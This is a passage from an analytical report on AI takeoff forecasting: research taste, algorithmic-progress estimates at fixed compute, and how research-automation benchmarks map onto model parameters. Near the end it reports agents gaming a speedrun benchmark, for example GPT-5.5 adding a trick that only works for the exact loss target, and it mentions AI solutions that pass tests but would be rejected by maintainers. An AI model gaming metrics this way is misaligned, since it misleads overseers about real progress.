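| *TasteVal*, before December 2025 | 15.7 | 0.19 | 10 percent longer |
| Lifland | 10 | 0.29 | 2 percent longer |
| Halstead | 8.1 | 0.36 | 3 percent shorter |
| Kokotajlo | 7.7 | 0.38 | 4 percent shorter |
| *TasteVal*, since December 2025 | 4.6 | 0.63 | 20 percent shorter |

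After ten doublings of software, the next doubling would take about a ninth as long as the first at the recent *TasteVal* rate, and about two thirds as long at Kokotajlo's rate. The confidence interval for the recent rate runs from 3.1 to 8.8 ECI points, and at 8.8 there would be almost no acceleration.

When Jaffe and Sherburn put the recent rate into the AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's other parameters, the share of simulations in which taste alone produces an acceleration rose from 51 to 88 percent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast. It assumes that the recent trend continues, that it holds for research at the scale of leading companies, and that the parts of taste they didn't measure improve just as fast. The evidence from *TASTE* makes the last assumption doubtful. A forecaster who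 accepts only the longer trend from before December 2025 would conclude that taste can't sustain an acceleration by itself.

### Varying the chooser and the compute

A better study would vary both who chooses the experiments and how much compute they get. Researchers could give the same problems to an older AI, a newer AI, typical human researchers and the best human researchers, and randomly assign each attempt 10, 20, 40 or 80 chip hours. The same coding agent would run all the experiments. If taste multiplies compute, as in the AI Futures Model, a chooser with twice the taste of another should do as well with 10 chip hours as the other does with 20, and as well with 40 as the other does with 80.

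If the advantage of better judgment shrinks as compute gets scarcer, then good judgment depends on running experiments, and the takeoff model's estimate of how much taste can advance research on a fixed stock of chips is too high. In some of the attempts, whoever chooses the experiments should also choose the problem, and researchers should later measure how much the results improve a larger AI model.

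*TasteVal* already includes a rough version of this test. When Jaffe and Sherburn cut the runs off early, Opus 5.5's multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 for every budget from 10 to 40 hours. This supports the model's assumption over a fourfold range of compute, though a researcher who knew that only 10 hours were available might plan differently. A takeoff driven by taste would need the assumption to hold over a much wider range.

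### Where taste comes from

People acquire research taste largely by running experiments. If AI does too, a shortage of chips would limit its taste as well as the number of experiments it can run. *Research is exploration* adds that taste loses value as the field moves on, so the key question is how far it carries over to new problems. Textbooks and interviews with experts could give AI a large one-time boost in taste at the start.

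Training compute, experiments and software have so far all grown together, so the improvement in taste that the AI Futures Model attributes to effective compute may partly come from having more experimental results to learn from. If so, m would be lower in a takeoff on fixed chips than past trends suggest, because experimental results would accumulate more slowly relative to software.

*On the Possibility of a Tastularity* argues that an AI with good enough research judgment wouldn't need new experiments, because it could infer what it needs for the next design from past experiments. Current models are far from this. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the earlier experiments in each run and their results. The best models have closed about half the gap in accuracy between repeating the last score and the limit set by random variation. If the trend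 continues, they will have closed 90 percent of it by about October 2030, which is much slower than the recent growth of the compute multiplier.

A more modest reply is that an AI can learn from every experiment its company has run, while a person sees only a small part of them. It might also learn more from each result by thinking about it for longer. The *TasteVal* tasks were new and had no published solutions, so the models' taste carries over to unfamiliar problems, at least when known methods can solve them. To measure how quickly that taste becomes outdated, researchers could test models without internet access on problems that depend on methods published after their training data ends.

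## How fast do algorithms improve when compute is held fixed?

The main evidence about β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, is how fast software efficiency has grown and how much research that growth took. But AI companies have bought more chips every year, so nobody has observed how fast frontier algorithms improve when compute is held fixed, and researchers have to infer it.

### Progress as a residual

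Suppose a company trains a model with 100 units of compute, and two years later a rival matches its benchmark scores with 10 units. The rival's software must be ten times as efficient, which is an improvement of about 3.2-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues compare this way of measuring software progress to the Solow residual. Economists use that residual, the growth in output that growth in labor and capital doesn't explain, to measure technological progress. Here, the residual is the gain in capability that growth in training compute doesn't explain.

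A residual also includes anything the researchers measured badly or not at all. Companies often don't publish how much compute they used. If the rival used 30 units rather than 10, the improvement was only 1.8-fold a year. If the rival trained its model on a larger model's answers, the 10 units leave out the compute used to train the larger model. Better training data and tuning a model to do well on the benchmarks also count as algorithmic progress.

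Some researchers pick a level of capability and draw a line through the models that reached it with less and less compute. Each line usually includes only a handful of models, so the slopes vary widely. Others fit a statistical model to all the data at once, which typically requires assuming that every company's software is equally good at any given time. Parker Whitfill showed that the resulting estimate of algorithmic progress is too low if the companies with the best algorithms also use the most compute, because the statistical model attributes some of the algorithms' effect to compute. If those companies use less compute than others, the estimate is too high, and the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

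### From threefold to tenfold a year

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which studied hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, an almost threefold improvement each year. The 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly improvements of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. The estimate is now mainly of historical interest because it covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and ends before companies began training models to reason at length before answering.

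Several other estimates are close to it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate, by Whitfill and two co-authors, of 3.5-fold a year for all of training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of about 4-fold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of around 3-fold based on the falling price of using open models. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the price of using a model reflects the cost of running it rather than training it. Forethought deliberately combined the two, averaging a doubling time of 8 months for training efficiency and one of about 4 months for efficiency in running models to get its estimate of 6 months.

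In February 2026 Anson Ho gave a much higher best guess of 10-fold a year in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. His guess includes post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or an agent. Post-training probably adds something. Forethought cites an analysis in which single post-training techniques often helped more in particular domains than using five times the compute would have. But companies publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to calculate a trend, and Ho admits that his number might change from one day to the next. He also describes a direct comparison that implies a lower rate, 2-fold to 5-fold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

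### Catching up with a known capability

The highest published estimates are of a different quantity, catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year. It fits trend lines to models released between 2023 and 2025, using an index of ten benchmarks to define levels of capability. The median line gave 16-fold a year and a weighted average gave 57-fold, but single lines ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. A critic suspected that two models trained with wasteful amounts of compute had inflated the results. Without those two, the median stayed at 16-fold and the average fell to 44-fold. The critic still distrusted the method,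 but expected the compute needed for one level of capability to fall about 13-fold over the following year.

These rates describe how little compute companies need to repeat what another company has already done. The followers know it is possible, often know roughly how, and can train on the outputs of the model they want to match. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model trained on the outputs of a larger one, which had to exist first. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities for 3 percent of the training compute.

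Progress at the frontier is measured by how much more compute older methods would need to match today's best model. Nobody wants to use that much compute on outdated methods, so researchers have to extrapolate from smaller training runs. But this is the quantity a takeoff model needs to project the growth of capabilities, because AI researchers improving the most capable model have no stronger model to copy. In principle, catch-up progress could continue at 60-fold a year while the frontier did not advance.

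Catch-up could still contribute to a takeoff by increasing the number of AI researchers, without making the best of them any smarter. If a company can copy its best model's research skills into a smaller model that takes less compute to run, it can run more AI researchers on the same chips.

### Better data

If efficiency improved 10-fold a year, it would have risen nearly a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model. Ho finds this hard to believe because the two models' designs aren't that different. Data may be part of the explanation. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that companies have replaced raw web text with data aimed at the skills they care about. He suspects that Meta's older Llama 2 knows far more than the newer Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008. Nobody tests for that, so the newer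 model's training looks more efficient. He also points out that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

If Millidge is right, the gains that the growth equation attributes to research effort came partly from data that companies bought. Whether those gains would continue in a takeoff depends on whether AI can make the data. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering web text gives a one-time boost, but AI could help design the tasks and simulated environments that companies use in post-training.

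### Algorithms that pay off at large scale

The other explanation is that some inventions become more valuable as training runs grow. Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace it to particular inventions in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started with a small modern Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, replaced its components one at a time with older ones, and measured how much more compute the model needed to perform equally well.

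No single component gave even a twofold gain. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range. A better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the network during training, gave 1.67-fold, and a better way to represent word order gave 1.44-fold. The gains also overlapped. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that Transformers replaced, the improvement was 7.9-fold, not the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Including published estimates for better data and for two techniques they couldn't easily test raises the total at this scale to about 76-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

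They then trained both kinds of network in a range of sizes, up to 20 million parameters for LSTMs and 29 million for Transformers. They measured the loss, a model's error in predicting text. As compute C increases, the loss falls towards a minimum that no model can beat:

loss − minimum = k × C^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers. When a Transformer gets 10 times as much compute, an LSTM therefore needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, times as much to match its loss, so the Transformer's compute advantage grows about 2.4-fold. In the experiments, this advantage rose from 7.9-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. Modernizing the Transformer's other components hardly changed α.

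Until 2022, the standard advice favored models that were too large and trained on too little data. Correcting this also mattered more as training runs grew. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction gave a 3.7-fold gain at the compute levels typical of notable models in 2023, if companies had followed the old advice. They put the gain from switching from LSTMs to Transformers at 352-fold and the gain from everything else at 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

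Cunningham and colleagues summarize the result as progress of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier, which correspond to gains of 100-fold and 22,000-fold over eleven years. The lower rate is therefore an upper limit for small models, and the higher rate reflects the total gain reported by Ho and colleagues, only part of which the experiments explain.

The exact numbers are not very reliable. As Ho notes, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude of compute. If the difference between the two exponents were a quarter larger, the total would rise from 3,360-fold to about 36,000-fold (2.6-fold a year), and if it were a quarter smaller, the total would fall to about 485-fold (1.8-fold a year). Researchers have also spent years learning to scale up Transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so tuning LSTMs carefully might shrink the gap.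 The finding that Transformers benefit more from scale is better supported, because an earlier study of speech models found the same.

Measured efficiency can therefore rise even when nobody invents anything. Suppose companies had trained the same modern type of Transformer every year and only increased its compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency relative to LSTMs would have grown 63 percent a year. Compared with a slightly simpler Transformer, its efficiency would have stayed at double. A forecaster who used LSTMs as the baseline would wrongly conclude that researchers were making good progress.

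### A takeoff without new chips

The usual formula for effective compute gives algorithms the same value at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues consider the opposite extreme, in which algorithms help only as far as compute has grown:

capability = min(S, T) × T

where T is training compute. If T is 100 and S is 50, capability is 5,000. Doubling S to 100 doubles capability to 10,000, but raising S to 1,000 adds nothing more until the company gets more chips. Under this equation, an enormous number of AI researchers could produce brilliant algorithms that nobody could use yet, and the takeoff would stall. Real algorithms are less extreme, since Transformers beat LSTMs even in the smallest runs that Gundlach and colleagues compared.

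A takeoff would begin with frontier-sized training runs, so the company would keep the full benefit of every existing algorithm that works best at large scale and lose only the extra benefit that comes with further growth. The closest historical parallel is someone who kept training models of the same small size from 2012 to 2023 while the leading companies scaled up. At 1.5-fold a year, that person's software efficiency would have doubled about every 20 months, compared with the 8 months that Ho and colleagues estimate. For very small runs, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law implies over ten years.

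But few people were trying to improve algorithms for someone with so little compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected their compute to keep growing. Developers had little reason to look for methods that work best on a fixed budget, and they couldn't have tested methods that need far more compute than they could get. AI researchers confined to a fixed stock of chips would look for algorithms that suit those chips, as academic groups already do to some extent.

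We can't tell these explanations apart using the record up to 2023, because compute grew throughout. More recent evidence slightly favors Cunningham and colleagues' suggestion. Ho observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data is the more likely reason, and companies can improve post-training data with the chips they already have.

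### The GPT-2 speedruns

Speedruns, in which programmers compete to train a small language model to GPT-2's level of loss as quickly as possible, are the closest thing to a record of progress at fixed compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that this training time has fallen 700-fold since 2019, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so this gain doesn't include the invention of the Transformer, which contributed most to progress in Gundlach and colleagues' account. In their small-scale experiments, four improvements to the Transformer, tested together, made it only 1.33 times as efficient. The speedruns therefore suggest that people can find large gains at a modest scale when they look for them.

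The two numbers aren't fully comparable. Training time falls when programmers write code that keeps the chips busier, whereas Gundlach and colleagues counted only calculations. The 700-fold figure also includes inventions made after 2023, and even the smallest version of GPT-2 has more than four times as many parameters as their largest Transformer.

The speedruns also hold performance fixed rather than compute, so the training run gets smaller with each new record. The series measures how small a training run can now match a result from 2019, which is catch-up progress. A takeoff model needs an estimate of how much better a language model people could now train with the compute of 2019. The two are equivalent only if efficiency gains don't depend on scale. Some tricks may also work only for this one target, and a model that predicts text equally well isn't necessarily as good at anything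 else. We also can't tell from a seven-year total whether progress is slowing down or how much work each improvement took. AI agents can now find some of the improvements too.

### From growth rates to the return to research

Estimating β also requires the growth rate of research effort, R. If progress has been steady, the growth equation implies

return to research = 1/β = (growth rate of S) / (growth rate of R)

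Growth rates here are natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors, so tripling every year is a rate of ln 3, or about 1.1. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth of research effort by averaging the growth rates of the number of researchers and of research compute, weighted by companies' spending on each. They assume that both inputs and software efficiency have tripled every year, so they get a return of exactly 1.

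Ho and Whitfill made a similar calculation in 2025 with data on OpenAI since late 2022. They put the growth rate of compute spending at 1.3 (3.7-fold a year), the growth rate of staff at 0.85 (2.3-fold), and compute's share of research spending at about 0.67. This implies that research effort grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15. Dividing the growth rate of software efficiency, 1.1, by 1.15 gives a return to research of about 0.95.

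That return applies when labor and compute grow together. When the stock of chips is fixed, only labor can grow, and in a Cobb–Douglas function with a labor share of one third, doubling labor raises research effort by just 26 percent. Ho and Whitfill therefore multiply the return by one third, which leaves about 0.3. When they instead measured research effort by the number of published papers, their central estimates for language models, computer vision and game-playing AI were above 1. Dividing those by three brings them below 1 as well. The reduction is smaller if better software also reduces the compute that experiments need.

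The table repeats the calculation for OpenAI with different rates of algorithmic progress.

| Growth in software efficiency per year | Return when labor and compute both grow | Return when only labor grows |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 0.35 | 0.1 |
| 2.1-fold (Gundlach and colleagues' total) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| 10-fold (Ho's guess in 2026) | 2.0 | 0.7 |
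| 33-fold | 3.0 | 1.0 |

Algorithms would have to improve about 33-fold a year to give a return of 1 with compute fixed. That rate is within both Ho's 80 percent interval and the range for catch-up progress, but no frontier estimate described here has a central value near it.

The growth of research effort is uncertain too. OpenAI's researchers build on academic work, and the number of academics and their supply of compute probably grow more slowly than OpenAI's. Including them would lower the estimated growth of effort and raise the estimated return. The recent surge in the compute OpenAI uses for internal coding raises the growth of effort, which lowers the estimated return unless algorithmic progress has sped up to match. The threefold estimate covers 2012 to 2023, while the data on OpenAI's staff and compute begin only in late 2022.

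Scale-dependent algorithms cause a bigger problem. If S grew partly because companies trained larger models with existing algorithms, research didn't produce that part of the growth, and a takeoff on fixed chips wouldn't repeat it. Subtracting that part lowers the estimated return, by about two thirds if the true rate at fixed compute is 1.5-fold a year rather than 3-fold. But if companies neglected algorithms that help at fixed compute because they expected more chips, subtracting it would underestimate what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed supply of chips.

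## What do research-automation benchmarks say about the models' parameters?

The growth rates in the last section mostly describe research done by people. Benchmarks measure how much of that research AI can do, but their scores aren't parameters of any takeoff model. A forecaster first has to convert a score into an arrival date for the automated coder, a share of research tasks or an amount of research effort. These conversions are usually less certain than the scores.

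### From a time horizon to an automated coder

METR gives AI agents tasks for which it knows or estimates how long people take, then fits an S-shaped curve showing how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the 50 percent time horizon is the human working time at which that curve crosses 50 percent.

The AI Futures Model's original method first relates past horizons to effective compute. The model's developers then guess what horizon an automated coder would need, and the model calculates how much more effective compute that horizon requires and when the company will have it.

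The last step depends on whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the one before. Suppose the horizon is now 16 hours and an automated coder needs a horizon of 16,000 hours (about eight years of full-time work), which is ten doublings away. If every doubling takes the same proportional increase in effective compute, the company needs ten such increases. If each doubling takes 10 percent fewer orders of magnitude than the one before, the company needs the equivalent of only 6.5 increases of the original size, and even an infinite horizon would take only ten. Changing this parameter can move the automated coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspects the time horizon is too poorly defined to settle the parameter's value.

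The available evidence is mixed. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) found that OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same steady rate, which gives no sign that horizon doublings were getting easier. But because both grew steadily, the data can't show how horizons would respond if compute growth changed. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that doublings are already getting easier on software tasks where an AI can easily check its own work. An agent that keeps noticing and fixing its mistakes can, in principle, finish a task of any length. Greenblatt bases his argument on demonstrations and his own projects rather than a series of measurements.

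Errors in the measured length of the horizon matter less than errors in the shape of its growth. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says its human times are probably too long, because the people it tests know less about each task than a professional would in their own job. If professionals would take half as long, the true horizon is half as long, and AIs would reach any given horizon one doubling later, or about four months at the recent pace that Anthropic cites. Greenblatt thinks horizons on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, which would add four to six months.

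METR also has too few long tasks to show whether doublings get easier at long horizons. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks, on publicly known topics. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a revised set of tasks in January, most estimates stayed within the old margins of error. But by spring, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks can measure.

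### From test scores to automated tasks

Davidson's 2023 model and *GATE* take as an input the share of all relevant tasks that AI can do. A benchmark's pass rate measures only the share of its own tasks that AI can do, which can be very different. If AI passes every test of a skill that takes up 10 percent of research, it has automated at most 10 percent of research, which in METR's model speeds up research labor by a factor of at most 1.11.

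CORE-Bench tests whether an AI can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic reports that AI systems' success rate rose from roughly 20 percent in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it grows 18-fold in fifteen months. Someone who treated CORE-Bench as a sample of all AI research would therefore estimate that the gap in Davidson's model between automating 20 percent of tasks and automating all of them is less than a 20-fold increase in effective compute, and would expect full automation very soon after partial automation.

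That inference fails because tasks within one benchmark resemble each other. An AI that can do a fifth of them is often close to doing the rest, whereas research includes very different kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues summarize Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview and OpenAI's for GPT-5.5. They find that models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimization problem but seldom solve complex debugging problems.

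Failures can therefore be more informative than successes. If debugging of that kind takes up 15 percent of research and AI rarely manages it, AI can do at most about 85 percent of the work, even if it scores well on everything else. Successes are weaker evidence because an automatic test can accept work that a person would reject. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI solutions that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems.

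### What a 52-fold speed-up is worth

Optimization tasks have continuous scores, so they can show how much better one model is than another even when both succeed. In RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, AI agents and human experts worked on the same machine learning problems. The agents did better when time was short, but the people overtook them when given more. The thresholds of 8 to 40 hours in recent system cards suggest that people would now need much more time to overtake agents, at least on problems of this type.

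Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without failing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-fold speed-up. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and that nobody should read it as a speed-up of real training.

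The score is easier to interpret as the time a person would need to match it, which METR (2026) calls a continuous time horizon in its survey of such metrics. If the researcher kept making the same percentage gains per hour, the 52-fold speed-up would take 2.85 times as long as the 4-fold one, or 11 to 23 hours, because 52 is 4 to the power of 2.85. The 3-fold speed-up would take about 3 to 6 hours. A 17-fold increase in the score would therefore correspond to only a 3.6-fold increase in the human working time replaced. People would probably slow down as the easy gains ran out, so the true figures for Mythos Preview are likely higher, but we can't tell how much higher without a longer human attempt.

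### Picking the low apples

Even a correct estimate of the human working time doesn't reveal what happens when the agent keeps going. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot picking apples. The robot is fast and cheap, but it can't reach the top of the tree. The share of possible improvements still undiscovered is

h × e^(−aH − bA) + (1−h) × e^(−aH)

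where h is the share within the agent's reach, H and A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and a and b are the rates at which they find improvements. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick. The second covers the high apples, which only people can.

Suppose a program has 100 possible improvements, of which the agent can find 30. Spending is in thousands of dollars, a is 0.1, and b is 1. The table shows how many improvements each finds when working alone.

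| Spending | People | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10 | 19 |
| $2,000 | 18 | 26 |
| $3,400 | 29 | 29 |
| $10,000 | 63 | 30 |
| $30,000 | 95 | 30 |

If every improvement makes the program 5 percent faster, the agent's 30 compound to a 4.3-fold speed-up, which would look impressive on a benchmark. But suppose people have already spent $20,000 on the program. They have found 86 of the improvements, and the agent can find only about four of the remaining 14, so it achieves a 1.2-fold speed-up.

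Running the agent twice doesn't help much either. A second $3,400 spent on it finds one more improvement, while a second $3,400 spent on people finds about 20. A company that spends well would switch from the agent to people after about $1,350, when another dollar achieves as much with either. By then the agent has found 22 improvements that would have cost about $2,510 in human labor, so the company has saved about $1,160. From then on, people find the same percentage of the remaining improvements per dollar as they would have without the agent. The saving is about 1 percent of a $100,000 project budget, even though the agent delivered a 4.3-fold speed-up on fresh code.

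Most takeoff models can't represent this pattern because they describe the state of software with a single number, S, and don't track whether the remaining improvements are easy or hard for AI. In those models, better AI speeds up research for as long as it is in use. In the apple-picking model, each new agent causes a jump, and then progress returns to the human pace until a more capable agent arrives.

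Some evidence supports the pattern. Cunningham and Shetty cite a 142-fold speed-up that an AI achieved in AlgoTune, a benchmark of numerical programs, by replacing ordinary Python code with calls to a standard fast library. In NanoGPT, the GPT-2 speedrun, two AI contributions cut training time by about 1.2 and 0.9 percent, while Muon, an optimizer that people invented for the speedrun, cut it by 21 percent. METR (2026), which classified the speedrun's records by the depth of their ideas, counts Muon as a breakthrough because developers of much larger models adopted it.

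But takeoff could still be fast under this model. If a new agent with a longer reach arrives every few months, the jumps could merge into fast and fairly smooth progress. The model also leaves out the possibility that human discoveries put new improvements within an agent's reach, and that agents help people find the difficult ones.

### The same budget for people and agents

METR (2026) calls the amount of spending at which people catch up with the agent, $3,400 in the example, an expenditure horizon. In July, METR published the first estimates of this horizon, using the NanoGPT speedrun. To make them, it estimated the cost of progress with human labor and then with agents.

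Two prolific contributors estimated that six of their records took about 140 hours of work and together reduced training time by 9.8 percent, or about 14 hours per 1 percent reduction. METR also had an AI model estimate the work behind every record, and raised the model's estimates by 58 percent to match the contributors' reports. The result was about 16 hours per 1 percent reduction in training time, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

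METR then had six AI models try to improve record 78, from March 2026, which trains the language model in about 86 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 on AI and chips over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no progress. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5 percent faster. Its horizon was $3,300, enough to pay for 22 hours of human work. METR estimates that the human labor in the whole speedrun was worth about $250,000.

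The horizon depends heavily on how much a 1 percent improvement costs people, which is poorly known. If it costs $1,000 rather than $2,500, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120. If it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. A tenfold change in the cost thus changes the horizon 120-fold. I would use the metric to compare AI models under the same assumptions, but I would not put the dollar figure into a takeoff model.

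The estimates may also be too low for today's agents. The starting program already included some improvements by AI, and 70 to 90 percent of the spending went on experiments because the agents had constant access to 32 chips. METR expects a better setup to reduce costs, but not to greatly increase the final speed-up. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the tests didn't include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. METR also tested agents working alone, while most researchers work with AI.

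The agents' progress doesn't entirely fit the apple-picking model. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 stopped improving early, as that model predicts for an agent with a fixed reach. But newer AI models kept improving up to $10,000 of spending, with diminishing returns. Their gains grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of spending, so each doubling of the budget added about the same amount.

### Is NanoGPT getting harder to improve?

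The human side of the comparison gives an estimate of β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. METR found that the labor needed for each 1 percent improvement stayed about the same while training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. In the growth equation, that means β is close to zero. If this held for AI research in general, almost any feedback from better AI would make progress accelerate.

The data aren't good enough for that conclusion. If β were 0.3, the bottom of Kwa's range, the labor needed for each further 1 percent gain in speed would rise by only 23 percent as speed doubled. Such an increase could easily be missed in METR's time estimates, since the AI model's estimates agreed only weakly with the contributors' own. At a β of 1, the labor would double, which would be harder to miss. The contributors also described two effects that cancelled out: good ideas became scarcer, but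 their tools and intuition improved. METR doubts that β would stay near zero over a wider range.

A longer record wouldn't necessarily give a better estimate. Before 2025, a 1 percent improvement cost only about $200, because contributors mostly imported methods others had already invented. Fitting one curve to the whole history would overstate how quickly ideas get harder to find, because much of the change came from contributors running out of methods to copy.

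### Easily checked work and false progress

Greenblatt estimates that AI's 50 percent time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need no new ideas than on METR's tasks. He had expected a factor of 4, and thinks a factor well over 100 is plausible. In March 2026, he estimated that the horizon on these tasks was between a month and several years.

When work is easy to check, companies can train AI on it using automatic checks, and the AI can then write its own tests and keep improving its work until it passes them. Poor judgment slows the AI down but rarely ruins the result. Easy checking helps less at high reliability, and Greenblatt expects time horizons at a 90 percent success rate to be hours or days rather than months.

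A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or about 17 months if the doubling time is four months. A forecaster who measured horizons only on easily checked tasks would therefore expect the automated coder about 17 months earlier than one who used METR's tasks. Which forecast is more accurate depends on how much of the work at an AI company is easy to check. Greenblatt thinks that not much current AI research is easy to check. An AI can easily check whether a faster version of a small experiment gives the same results, or whether new instructions for an agent raise a benchmark score. Checking an optimization of a full training run requires expensive experiments, and choosing and interpreting research usually takes judgment.

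The share could grow, however. If AI became vastly better at easily checked work, companies might find ways to make progress with huge numbers of small experiments, even if those are a poor substitute for large ones today. A forecaster who assumes the share will stay at its current level would then underestimate AI's effect on research.

Agents can appear to make progress without making any, even on tasks with a clear score. In METR's tests, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to improve the training program, but the gains disappeared when METR ran the programs again. GPT-5.5 had its program stop updating part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target, a trick that works only for that exact target. The speedrun's maintainer judged that about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth keeping. METR's expenditure horizons include the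 rest, so they overstate the useful research these agents did.

### What each benchmark can bound

| Benchmark | Parameter | What the result can bound |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Effective compute needed for an automated coder | At most as many doublings remain as from 16 hours to the required horizon, if METR's tasks are representative |
| CORE-Bench and debugging tests | Share of research tasks that AI can do | Failure at necessary work sets an upper limit on the share; success adds at most that work's weight |
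| Anthropic's training-code task | AI's contribution to research effort | Probably an upper limit on the speed-up of similar code that people have already optimized |
| Expenditure horizon on NanoGPT | AI's contribution to research effort | Roughly a lower limit for people and AI working together on such problems, and an upper limit for agents alone on work that is harder to check |
| Human labor on NanoGPT | β | Some evidence against values near 1, for small and cheap experiments |

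None of these results bounds the elasticity of substitution between labor and experiment compute. NanoGPT is especially unsuited to estimating it because its experiments are so cheap. The two contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips, and one told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." The benchmarks also provide little evidence about how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, or about how fast research taste improves, which requires tests designed to isolate it.

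The expenditure horizon will also eventually stop working as a measure, because once an agent beats people at every budget, the two curves no longer cross and the horizon has no finite value. METR suggests that the ratio of human cost to agent cost for the same result would still be informative. Researchers could measure that ratio for successive models on the same problems, recording the cost of experiments separately, to see how quickly AI research labor gets cheaper as AI improves. That rate is part of λ, the strength of the feedback from better software to research effort.

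## Is the feedback from AI to AI research strong enough to sustain an acceleration?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues used published data to estimate the strength of the loop in which better AI speeds up research and research improves AI. They estimated that the loop was a little over half as strong as it would need to be to sustain an acceleration, but one plausible change to their inputs would make it strong enough.

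### The 15 percent threshold

Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is:

return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability per unit of software efficiency > 1

Suppose a company hires more researchers, and their work eventually makes its AI software 10 percent more efficient. If the product of the three terms is 0.5, the better AI adds enough research effort to produce a further gain of 5 percent, which leads to another of 2.5 percent, and so on, for a total of about 20 percent. If the product is greater than 1, each round adds more than the one before. In the growth equation, the first term is 1/β and the other two together make up λ, so the product is greater than 1 when λ exceeds β, the same condition as before.

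Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research to 1 because they assume that software efficiency and research effort both triple every year. For the third term, they use the ECI scores of models trained with different amounts of compute. The score rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute, or about 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute. They assume that a gain in software efficiency has the same effect as an equal gain in compute.

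The middle term must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more ECI point has to raise research effort by at least about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by 15 percent.

### A fourfold uplift over 16 points

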